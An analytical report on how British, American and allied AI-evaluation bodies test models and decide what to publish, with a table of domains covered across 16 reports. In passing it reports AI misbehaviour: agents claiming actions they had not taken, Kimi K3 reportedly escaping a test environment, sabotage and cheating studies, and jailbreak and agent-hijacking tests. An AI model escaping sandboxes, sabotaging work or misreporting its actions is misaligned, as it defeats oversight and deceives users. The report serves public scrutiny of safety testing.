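The US Commerce Department published the joint text through NIST. The text begins with the finding that Kimi K3 performed "significantly below the most recent frontier cyber-capable models", then says that the model beat GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A chart compares the best American and Chinese models over time. AISI's one-line summary also emphasizes the gap, saying that Kimi K3 trails the leading American closed models.

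UK AISI's study of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, from earlier the same month, is about open models in general, not Chinese ones. It warns that releasing the weights of a model with dangerous cyber skills creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", since nobody can withdraw the copies. UK AISI's report on Mythos Preview ends with practical advice, such as installing security updates and controlling who has access to systems. The Kimi K3 assessment contains no advice and no general warning about open weights. It is also more restrained than Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's comments on the DeepSeek report in 2025.

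Shen thought the assessment challenged Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open models. In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna quoted only the finding about safeguards and left out the gap between Kimi K3 and the American models. He added that Kimi K3 had since escaped an outside group's test environment and reached the open internet.

The finding about safeguards can't be compared with results for the US models, because the institutes tested those models with their outer filters switched off. The public versions might have refused the same tasks, but UK AISI's six-hour jailbreak of GPT-5.5 suggests that a skilled attacker could have got similar help from an American model that spring.

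## Joint tests by the international network: languages, fraud and data leaks

The British and American institutes also belong to a wider network set up in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network has published reports on three joint exercises, and Singapore and South Korea followed these with a test of their own. All the models named in these reports were already public, and there is no sign that the unnamed ones were unreleased.

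| Published | Models | Languages | Subjects | Led by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | 14 | Mathematics, reading, general knowledge | US, UK, Singapore |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 10 | Privacy, crime, intellectual property, jailbreaks; cyber | Singapore, Japan, UK |
| July 2025 | Not named | 9 | Fraud and leaks of sensitive information; cyber | Singapore, UK |

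### The pilot: learning to test together

In the pilot, American, British and Singaporean staff ran Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on three public tests. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the passage does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. MMMLU tests knowledge in 14 languages. None of the three covers hazards, and the institutes acknowledged that the first two were probably too easy for current models, but this hardly mattered because the pilot was a practice run.

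The institutes' methods differed enough to change the scores. On GSM8K, Singapore first got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. Staff read one another's code and transcripts and traced the differences to how the software extracted answers from the model's text and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

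On SQuAD2.0, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. The American team asked the model to reason before answering and spent longer on its prompts, partly to see how much such choices mattered. This nine-point spread for one model is as large as many of the gaps between different models in the UK–US reports.

Only the American institute ran MMMLU. Llama did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The prompts' examples of step-by-step reasoning were all in English, which may explain part of the gap. The members concluded that native speakers could make such tests fairer.

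### Safeguards in ten languages

The second exercise took up that suggestion and tested safeguards in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that, because models are used around the world, "it is critical that they represent different languages and cultures accurately and sensitively". They also warned developers that "safety in English may not necessarily translate to safety in non-English settings".

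The UK–US reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 include no tests of this kind. CAISI later tested Chinese models in several languages, but those tests covered general knowledge and Communist Party narratives.

The network took 699 prompts from three existing datasets, and its members translated them or corrected machine translations. Singapore ran them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2, two open-weight models. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew the language then graded them again. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm. If the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

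On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The network named the two models but did not disclose which score belonged to which. Scores in other languages were mostly slightly lower than in English, and all were within about 10 to 15 points of the English score. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave an acceptable answer to only about half of the jailbreak prompts. These low scores may be partly due to the set-up, because the testers put the system's instructions and the attack into a single message, which made it less clear which the model should obey.

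English did not always score highest. On privacy, it scored below the best of the other languages by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A common fault in the English answers was to open with a warning and then give the information anyway.

The automated grader often missed this pattern and marked such answers as acceptable. It disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The UK–US reports also relied on automated graders, and a grader that agrees well with people in English may do much worse in another language.

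Translation can also change what a question tests. Canadian staff graded the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the model had no infringement to refuse.

Britain led a separate cyber strand to test whether a model's hacking ability depends on the language of the task. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench, using translations supplied by Japan and South Korea, and on 13,000 prompts from a private French benchmark. The United States helped with the analysis. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' summary for the Paris summit, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), contains no cyber scores, so the question remains open. The members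 cautioned against reading the results of either strand as a sign that a system was unsafe or fit for release.

### Agents that commit fraud or leak information

In the third exercise, published in July 2025, the network's members switched from testing chatbots to testing agents. The United States was not among the nine participants. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources says the United States did attend the Vancouver meeting where the network presented the results.

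Singapore led the strand on fraud and sensitive information. France and Kenya contributed tasks, and Australia, Japan and South Korea checked Singapore's grading of the English results. Hindi replaced Cantonese and Malay, leaving nine languages. The full report, Seah, Zheng and colleagues' *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026), describes three kinds of task:

- The user asks for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. The agent should refuse.
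- The user asks for something harmless, but an attacker tries to hijack the agent into sending out private data or money. The agent should ignore the planted instruction.
- The user asks for something harmless that could easily go wrong. For example, the agent has to post some tweets from a file, and one of them contains a password. It should leave the password out or ask what to do.

The third kind has no counterpart in the UK–US reports, since nobody in it is trying to cause harm.

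The agents were a large closed model (Model A) and a smaller open-weight model (Model B). Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, with rates from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, with rates from 14% to 35%. All of these rates were below the lowest rate for any category in the previous exercise.

An agent failed these tests if it carried out all or part of a harmful action, refused a harmless request, or could not work the tools. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. The pass rate therefore reflects competence as well as safety, which makes it a poor basis for comparison with the chatbot tests.

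The Farsi results show how misleading this can be. When the user's request was harmless, both models did better in Farsi than in English, particularly on tasks involving sensitive information. The Canadian team examined the failures and found that the models often left harmful tasks half finished in Farsi because they were less able to use the tools, not because they were more careful. The team expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

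Differences between languages are also uncertain because each language had only 156 tasks, each run once. Model A passed 89 tasks (57.1%) in English and 74 (47.4%) in Farsi. Each rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of this size could be due to chance. Overall results were slightly better in English, but only because of Model A. Model B did better in French (35%) than in English (24%).

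Automated graders were less reliable for agents than they had been for chatbots. The two graders the network tried disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The graders were usually too lenient. In one task, the user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, and the graders classified the request as harmless.

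### Cyber tests of the test settings

UK AISI led the cyber strand and ran the tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped to analyse the results. The testers ran two open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench and on InterCode, a set of 79 easier tasks. To see which settings change an agent's score, they varied the prompt, the tools, the token limit and the temperature one at a time. Temperature controls how random a model's output is.

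Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though this has not held for the stronger models that UK AISI tested in 2026. One model did worse at high temperatures. Seah and colleagues' detailed results show the drop for Model E, but their list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both name Model F.

Faults in the test environment were probably a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of them, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The tasks were still solvable, but some of those failures may reflect the environment more than the model.

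### Data leaks without an attacker

Singapore and South Korea thought the risk of accidental leaks deserved its own test. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* that earlier research had concentrated on attackers, and they called everyday leakage "a first-order agent-safety concern".

The institutes gave three unnamed agents 12 ordinary office and personal tasks, with no attacker and no malicious user. In one task, the agent has to prepare two new employees for their jobs using files from the people they are replacing. The files contain useful handover notes as well as private information that the newcomers should not see. In others, the agent deals with refunds, books flights or manages a code repository. Each institute built its own version of the test environment to see whether the findings depended on how it was built.

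The scoring improves on the 2025 exercise by separating safety from competence, so an agent can't look safe simply by failing early. Each task has 5 to 15 yes-or-no criteria, some for doing the job correctly and others for handling data properly. If an agent never sends an email, the testers exclude the criterion about keeping secrets out of that email from its safety score, and they record how often this happens.

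No agent completed all 12 tasks correctly and safely. This standard is strict, since failing one of 60 to 180 criteria is enough to miss it. It is more telling that agents often completed a task but looked up data they did not need or passed it to the wrong people. A company that checked only whether the work got done would have missed these leaks. Some agents also claimed to have taken actions they had not taken.

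### A new name and a focus on measurement

In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Britain became its coordinator, and the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a response to the pace of AI development.

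UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) reports that the network's members agree evaluators should consider different languages and cultures, because "safeguards may work differently depending on where and how a system is used". The American centre described its own purpose differently, saying in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that it took part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

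The network now publishes advice on how to test, and it appears not to have run another exercise as large as the one in July 2025. Its first guide, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is for outside evaluators who want to run existing tests with automatic grading. It does not cover safeguard tests, agent tests, expert assessment, uplift studies or tests of how a model tends to behave, which together make up most of the British and American work on misuse and misalignment. It also warns that automation can lead evaluators to focus on what is easy to score. The members plan to turn to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

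### Reports by other governments

Only the British and American governments appear to have published pre-deployment evaluations of named frontier models. South Korea's science ministry confirmed in August 2026 that its AI Safety Institute had evaluated 42 models, none before release. Money Today's *[Exclusive] Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) also reported that the country had no legal or institutional channel for receiving unreleased models.

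The ministry also said that Japan, Singapore, the EU, Canada, France and Australia had published no evaluations of commercial models. Its survey was not thorough, because it credited Britain only with the two joint projects with the United States and overlooked UK AISI's reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Singapore's scores for Llama in the 2024 pilot are also a small exception to the ministry's claim, though they did not concern a risk. Nothing else in the network's publications contradicts the ministry.

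In December 2025, South Korea published a safety evaluation of Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao. Kanana scored higher than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on various safety tests, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Edaily described the two foreign models as similar in scale to Kakao's. Mistral 0.3 was a small model from 2024, so Kanana was well short of the frontier.

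Other members have focused on other work. The EU's AI Office helped run the 2025 cyber tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Japan AISI's annual report, *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), lists the institute's main activities as guides to evaluation, standards, international cooperation and work with industry.

The Korean institute's interests are closer to those of UK AISI. Korea AISI's *AI Safety Assessment* lists help with chemical or biological weapons and the evasion of human oversight as examples of risks that need national attention, and the institute also tests models for offensive cyber skills. But its May 2026 list of 42 models gave little more than their names and the subjects tested. Its joint study of data leaks with Singapore was in effect its first report with detailed figures, according to 이 (2026) in *'깜깜이'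 평가 벗는다…AI안전연구소, 모델 성적표 공개 기조로*. The institute's director, Kim Myung-joo, said that it would publish as much as possible from then on unless the company concerned refused, and that it might still withhold some models' names.

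## What governments test but do not publish

By November 2024 UK AISI had evaluated 16 models, but the joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet that month was its first on a named frontier model. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but it and its predecessor had published only five model reports, not counting the practice run on Llama 3.1. These counts aren't strictly comparable, since one report can cover several models and CAISI may count tests of different versions separately. Even so, most of the testing has not led to a public report.

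### The missing British biology results

UK AISI withheld its biology findings from both 2024 reports and has given no reason specific to those tests. In its 2024 account of how it evaluates models, the institute said its general policy was to publish a selection of results and withhold proprietary, sensitive or national-security information. It also planned to keep details of its methods confidential to prevent people from manipulating the tests. This general policy doesn't explain why the institute published detailed cyber results but none of its biology results.

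The biology findings AISI has released elsewhere are a better guide. In May 2024 it reported that several unnamed models did about as well as people with PhD-level training on more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions. On 26 October 2026 it published two more biology studies. One tested whether coding agents can rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the originals would be less effective. The other found that filtering dangerous material out of the training data of open-weight protein models works, but that further training may undo the effect.

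AISI is therefore willing to publish on biology, but its list of posts, which runs to late October 2026, has no report devoted to the biology results of a named frontier model. A would-be poisoner could use such results to choose a model. Publishing them could also embarrass a company that had voluntarily given the institute access. Either reason would explain the absence. The need to protect the questions is a weaker explanation, because UK AISI published scores on 32 private cyber tasks without releasing the tasks.

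Other domains are missing from the model reports because the UK's AISI usually studies them as general questions across several models, not because it keeps the results secret. It has published research on how models persuade people and flatter users, whether they can copy themselves to other machines or break out of a test environment, and how they might assist fraud.

### Pooled results in the Trends Report

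UK AISI publishes its biology and chemistry findings mainly in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which mostly does not name the models. The institute reported that models had overtaken biology PhDs on private questions in early 2024, and that models had become better than PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

In its most worrying result, non-experts with a model were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible protocol for viral recovery, which means recreating a virus from its genetic material. US AISI had said in 2024 that judging real biological risk required this kind of uplift result, which compares people working with and without AI. The result concerns written protocols, though, which a person would still have to carry out in a laboratory.

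The report also describes an improvement in safeguards. UK AISI's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later. That is roughly a fortyfold increase in the time required, but two models aren't enough to establish a trend across the industry.

Pooling the findings lets the institute warn the public about a capability without advertising a product, but readers can't use them to compare companies or check a developer's claims about its own model. For example, OpenAI said that o1 did not enable non-experts to create a biological threat. The viral recovery result is directly relevant to that kind of claim, but readers can't tell whether it applies to o1.

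### Results in developers' system cards

Developers sometimes disclose government tests that the governments have not reported. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 named both institutes as pre-release testers and listed three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber; and autonomous capabilities. It gave no scores. Neither institute published its own report on the release, so the public knew which domains they had covered only from the card.

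Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI but none found by CAISI. CAISI was still testing frontier models, according to Transformer's sources, and appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to withdraw it. CAISI may have found nothing new, or reported its findings privately.

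OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra is a useful supplement to UK AISI's own post because it gives the institute's alignment results separately for unclear and explicit instructions.

Companies choose what goes into their system cards, which limits the cards' value as evidence. Readers knew what the o1 card had left out only because the governments had published their own report. A domain's appearance in a card is good evidence that someone tested it, but a missing domain may have gone untested or the company may have chosen not to mention it.

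### Nuclear risk and the Department of Energy

None of the British or American model reports has a section on nuclear or radiological weapons. For the two 2024 reports, at least, this is because US agencies divide the work. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Biden put US AISI in charge of voluntary, unclassified testing for risks such as cyber, biology, chemical weapons and autonomy. He excluded nuclear risk from its role and assigned it to the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) maintains the country's nuclear weapons. He directed the NNSA to build the capacity for both classified and unclassified tests, and the National Security Agency to develop classified tests of cyber capabilities.

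American law makes it unusually hard to test AI models' knowledge of nuclear weapons in the open. Information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment anyone produces it. An answer key would therefore be classified, and even marking a model's answer as correct could confirm a secret. A company without access to classified information can't mark the answers. OpenAI acknowledged this in o1's system card, where it wrote that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy.

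Anthropic has given more detail about its work with the NNSA, which began in February 2024. The company does not publish the results, according to the Claude Opus 4 card, and the agency gives even Anthropic only high-level measures and guidance. In August 2025 the two announced a classifier, developed through this work, that separates dangerous questions about nuclear technology from harmless ones with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. That figure applies only to the filter around the model, and how much help the model could give a weapons programme without it remains secret.

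On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a newer directive, a memorandum on AI for national security. According to the summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it also directs the Energy Secretary, along with the Defense Secretary and others, to work with companies on the security of data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing. This work aims to protect AI systems, and the summary does not mention testing what models know about nuclear weapons.

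### The order of June 2026

On 2 June, President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which tells the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role, through the Secretary of Commerce.

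The order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The general public may have to wait longer than that limited group. The order rules out using this section of the order to create a licensing requirement.

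The order does not require publication. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and access comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, read the order as letting the NSA's director decide when to share, but the relevant sentence may refer only to deciding which models are covered. The testing process covers only cyber. The order does not mention biology, so it doesn't explain why the government would withhold biology results.

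NIST's previous agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out. The institutes chose to publish the joint reports of 2024, and no rule required them to continue.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework. The White House finalised it in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the nonprofit Protect Democracy had criticised the secrecy and federal agencies faced a lawsuit (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). Protect Democracy's suit under the Freedom of Information Act led to an agreement with the government in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director then declined in a letter to produce key documents, according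 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

By early November, the public knew what the president had asked for but not the details of what the agencies had built, including the threshold for a covered model and any rules on publishing results. The agencies may also be unable to do the work. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, noted that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

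### Did the White House stop CAISI's reports?

The claim that the administration had halted CAISI's public reporting originated in a Wall Street Journal story by Amrith Ramkumar, "White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow", published on 9 June, a week after the order. Budd cited the story in a letter to the White House on 26 June, and Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes it. Unnamed sources told the Journal that officials, including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, had directed CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the agencies implemented the order. The officials worried that models such as Mythos could assist cyberattacks or the development of biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing internally.

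Yet CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. A report on GLM-5.3 followed in September. Both July reports appeared while implementation was still going on, since the agencies' deadline was 1 August and the White House finalised the framework that month. The simplest explanation, that the pause had ended, therefore fits the dates badly.

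A pause that applied only to some models fits the three reports better. All three are about Chinese models that anyone could already use, and in his AI Action Plan the president had told CAISI to evaluate such models. A warning about Mythos would not be a reason to suppress a report on GLM-5.2. Alternatively, the White House may have approved each report as an exception. The Kimi K3 assessment did not name American models, although the GLM-5.2 report had, which suggests some caution about them.

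If the pause covered only American models, it had little visible effect, because the American institute had not published a report on an American model since o1 in December 2024. The pause may have stopped reports that the institute was preparing, but no public evidence confirms that.

Some publication continued, though later accounts often treat the halt as total. In his August letter to Lutnick, Khanna asked why the administration had blocked CAISI from publishing model assessments, but he also quoted its assessment of Kimi K3. The ABC News story of 8 November described the centre as no longer publishing its research. Taken literally, that is too sweeping, given the September report on GLM-5.3 and NIST's later draft guidance on uplift, although the guidance contains no assessment of any company's model.

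Transformer reported that in May, before the order, the Commerce Department also removed a section of its website describing CAISI's new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without explanation.

### The case for secrecy

The best argument for withholding results is that some of them would help an attacker. Anyone can use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it. A detailed account of where a model fails in a biological task shows a malicious user which steps need other help, and a list of scores by model shows where to look for it. Budd wanted CAISI to keep publishing but accepted that foreign governments might steal the technology or tamper with it.

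Secrecy also helps keep private test questions out of models' training data. The institutes also depend on companies to provide unreleased models, and a company that expects a damaging report might stop cooperating. South Korea's institute has publicly promised to publish unless the company concerned refuses.

These arguments support different amounts of secrecy. A jailbreak usually stops being dangerous once the developer has fixed it, so evaluators need only delay publication. UK AISI did roughly this with GPT-5.5, reporting its jailbreak only after OpenAI had updated the model's safeguards. Evaluators can also withhold test questions and still publish the scores. The results themselves are risky to publish only for nuclear weapons and perhaps for the most sensitive biology.

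Keeping everything inside government also carries a security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that collecting sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### The case for disclosure

Budd argued for publication mainly on practical grounds. He said that open findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models through its reports before they adopted the models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

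The accountability argument became more pressing in June, when the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models. It then delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. According to Transformer, the decision about Anthropic emerged from a struggle among the president's advisers, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on it. Without the test results, nobody outside the government could judge whether the models were dangerous enough to justify withdrawing them. In August, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand asked the administration for its policy on limiting access to advanced models, according to MLex's *US Senate Democrats ask White House for clarity on AI model assessment* (2026). They warned that even justified interventions can do harm if the process is "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", CyberScoop reported.

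Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry, now that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Both could well happen, but outsiders can check whether findings were altered or muted only if they can see them.

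Publication also lets people check how developers respond to findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026) examined 449 evaluation reports by governments, academics and other organisations, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate company response on the public record. To count, a response had to be a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard, that the company publicly attributed to the finding. The 154 may therefore include problems that companies fixed without saying so.

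All 179 findings were public, but most drew no documented response, which complicates a simple case for openness. Still, nobody could have done the count for findings that stayed secret. The result suggests that publishing findings is not enough, and that developers should also have to state what they did about them.

The argument for secrecy is weakest for the names of the domains. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a government tested a model for biological misuse on a certain date with certain safeguards switched off. Anthropic disclosed similar information in 2025 when it listed the areas that the two institutes had tested in Claude Opus 4.

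## The domains compared across the reports

Neither institute publishes a list of the domains it has tested in each model, so outsiders have to compile one from the reports that contain results. The table below covers 16 of these reports, from November 2024 to October 2026, in which the British institute, the American institute, or both assessed named frontier models.

### What counts as covering a domain

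A domain counts only if the report gives results for it, whether as a score, a chart or a stated finding. UK AISI's unpublished biology tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 don't count, so the biology entries for those two models use only American results. The finding that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks counts, although UK AISI and CAISI gave no refusal rate.

Only results for the models a report is about count, not results for reference models. General science tests don't count as biology. FrontierScience and GPQA include biology questions, but CAISI didn't report a separate biology score. CAISI's background figures on Z.ai's revenue don't count as adoption, but UK AISI's estimates of what an attack on a cyber range costs count as cost. Refusals of biological requests count under both biology and safeguards if the report gives separate results for them.

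Choosing the rows also takes some judgement. The table leaves out papers about methods, studies of general trends, and the international network's exercises. The Llama 3.1 pilot would have had a dash in every domain anyway. The table also leaves out the American hijacking tests of January 2025, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to try out a method, and UK AISI's incident report, which disclosed an accident. It includes the later investigation of Mythos 5 because UK AISI tested the model again in simulation. A looser rule would add, for example, a study from early 2026 in which AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, but that would only increase cyber's lead.

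In the table, "joint" means both institutes took part. A dash means the report gives no results for the domain, though someone may still have tested it.

| Report | Developer's country | Tested before release? | Biology | Cyber | Software and AI development | Safeguards | Agent hijacking | Unprompted misbehaviour | Political content | Cost or adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
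| Nov 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet (joint) | US | Yes | Ability, refusals | Yes | Both | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Dec 2024: o1 (joint) | US | Yes | Ability | Yes | Both | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sep 2025: DeepSeek R1, R1-0528, V3.1 (CAISI) | China | No | – | Yes | Software | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Both |
| Nov 2025: Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5; GPT-5 (UK AISI) | US | Opus 4.5 only | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
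| Dec 2025: Kimi K2 Thinking (CAISI) | China | No | – | Yes | Software | – | – | – | Yes | Adoption |
| Apr 2026: Mythos Preview (UK AISI) | US | Not on general release | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Apr 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview (UK AISI) | US | Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview only | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Apr 2026: GPT-5.5 (UK AISI) | US | Unclear | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
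| May 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI) | China | No | – | Yes | Software | – | – | – | – | Cost |
| Jul 2026: GLM-5.2 (CAISI) | China | No | Refusals | Yes | Software | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Jul 2026: GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro (UK AISI) | China | No | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Cost |
| Jul 2026: GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol; Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview (UK AISI) | US | Not stated | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
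| Jul 2026: Kimi K3 (joint) | China | No, but before its weights were public | – | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Sep 2026: GLM-5.3 (CAISI) | China | No | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Sep 2026: GPT-6 Astra (UK AISI) | US | Yes | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Oct 2026: Mythos 5 (UK AISI) | US | Not on general release | – | – | – | – | – | Yes | – | – |

### The main patterns

Cyber is the most common domain, with results in 11 of the 16 reports. The other five cover unprompted misbehaviour, and no report gives results for both. In three of those five, UK AISI observed the cheating, GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks and Mythos 5's behaviour during hacking exercises. It was measuring what the models did, not how well they could hack. The other two reports studied sabotage and involved no hacking. Cyber tasks therefore appear in 14 of the 16 reports.

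Only three reports have biology results. The institutes published scores for biological ability in both 2024 reports and in none since. The only later biology results are for GLM-5.2, where CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions. The first report, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also tested refusals. In its safeguards section, US AISI and UK AISI broke down the American jailbreak results by type of request, and one type combined chemical and biological weapons with drugs. Under the attacks, the model complied with most requests of every type tested. The three other later reports on Chinese models have no biology results of either kind.

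DeepSeek's biology cell is empty because CAISI's summary gives one response rate for all its malicious jailbreaking requests, without separating those on harmful biology.

Software and AI development appears in six reports, all of them wholly or partly American. Both 2024 reports tested whether agents could improve machine-learning models, but the four later ones tested only ordinary programming. No report since the one on o1 includes a score for how well a model does AI research. UK AISI's sabotage studies gave models AI research tasks, but to test whether the models would do the work honestly.

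Safeguards results appear in five reports, two on American models and three on Chinese ones. They come and go without an obvious trend.

The reports cover political content only in 2025, and only for Chinese models. Khanna asked for an answer by 1 September on whether future Chinese models would be tested for it, but CAISI's next assessment, of GLM-5.3, included no such tests. By then, five consecutive reports on Chinese models, including one by UK AISI alone, had contained no political results.

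Only five reports in the table, all British, test for unprompted misbehaviour, and all the models in them are American. The closest American counterpart is CAISI's search of its own records for cheating, but it gave rates by benchmark, not by model. No report in the table tests whether a Chinese model misbehaves without being asked.

Only two reports cover agent hijacking, and both are American evaluations of Chinese models. But CAISI has called hijacking "a key area of focus" in its work on the security of AI systems generally, so the problem isn't necessarily limited to Chinese models. Four reports, one of them British, cover cost or adoption, and all four evaluate Chinese models.

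The rule about subjects makes some evidence on American models easy to miss. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report also includes hijacking and safeguard tests of GPT-5.5 and three versions of Claude Opus. Government evidence on GPT-5.5's defences therefore appears in both that report and UK AISI's report on GPT-5.5. None of CAISI's reports on Chinese models covers in comparable depth how American models behave when nobody is attacking them.

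Only the reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (four domains), o1 (three) and GPT-6 Astra (one) are clearly based entirely on tests done before release. CAISI's report on DeepSeek covers the most domains, with six, followed by its report on GLM-5.2, with five. Both concern models that anyone could already download. No report published after the middle of July 2026 has results in more than two domains.

### When one label covers different tests

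"Security" is the most confusing term. It can mean protecting the public from a malicious user, which is the purpose of refusals and filters, or protecting a user from an outside attacker, which agent hijacking tests measure.

CAISI has not used "security" consistently. In September 2025 it announced that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in "performance, cost, security and adoption". The findings on hijacking and jailbreaking fit under "security", while those on cyber skill fit under "performance". In the GLM-5.2 report of July 2026, "agent security" covered only hijacking, and jailbreaking had moved to a part called "safeguards". The UK's AI Security Institute uses "security" in its name in a still broader sense.

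GLM-5.2 resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried, but it never refused to work on browser exploits. A single good or bad rating for "security" would have been wrong about one of these two behaviors.

UK AISI's website has similar problems with labels. AISI files its posts on jailbreaking, sabotage and cheating under "Red Team", although jailbreaking concerns defences against a user, while sabotage and cheating concern the model's own conduct. Both October 2026 posts under "Chem-Bio" are about biology, so counting the posts under that heading would overstate the amount of work on chemistry.

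The rows for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-5.2 show how far a count of labels can mislead. All four domains in the 2024 report appear again in CAISI's report of July 2026, which adds agent hijacking. On labels alone, the overlap is four out of four, and it looks as if government testers kept to the same programme for 20 months and then extended it. The contents of the four domains are much less alike:

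- Cyber is the closest match. Both reports used capture-the-flag tasks, and the later one added exploits for a real browser component.
- In software and AI development, the 2024 tests included training better machine-learning models. The 2026 tests covered only programming.
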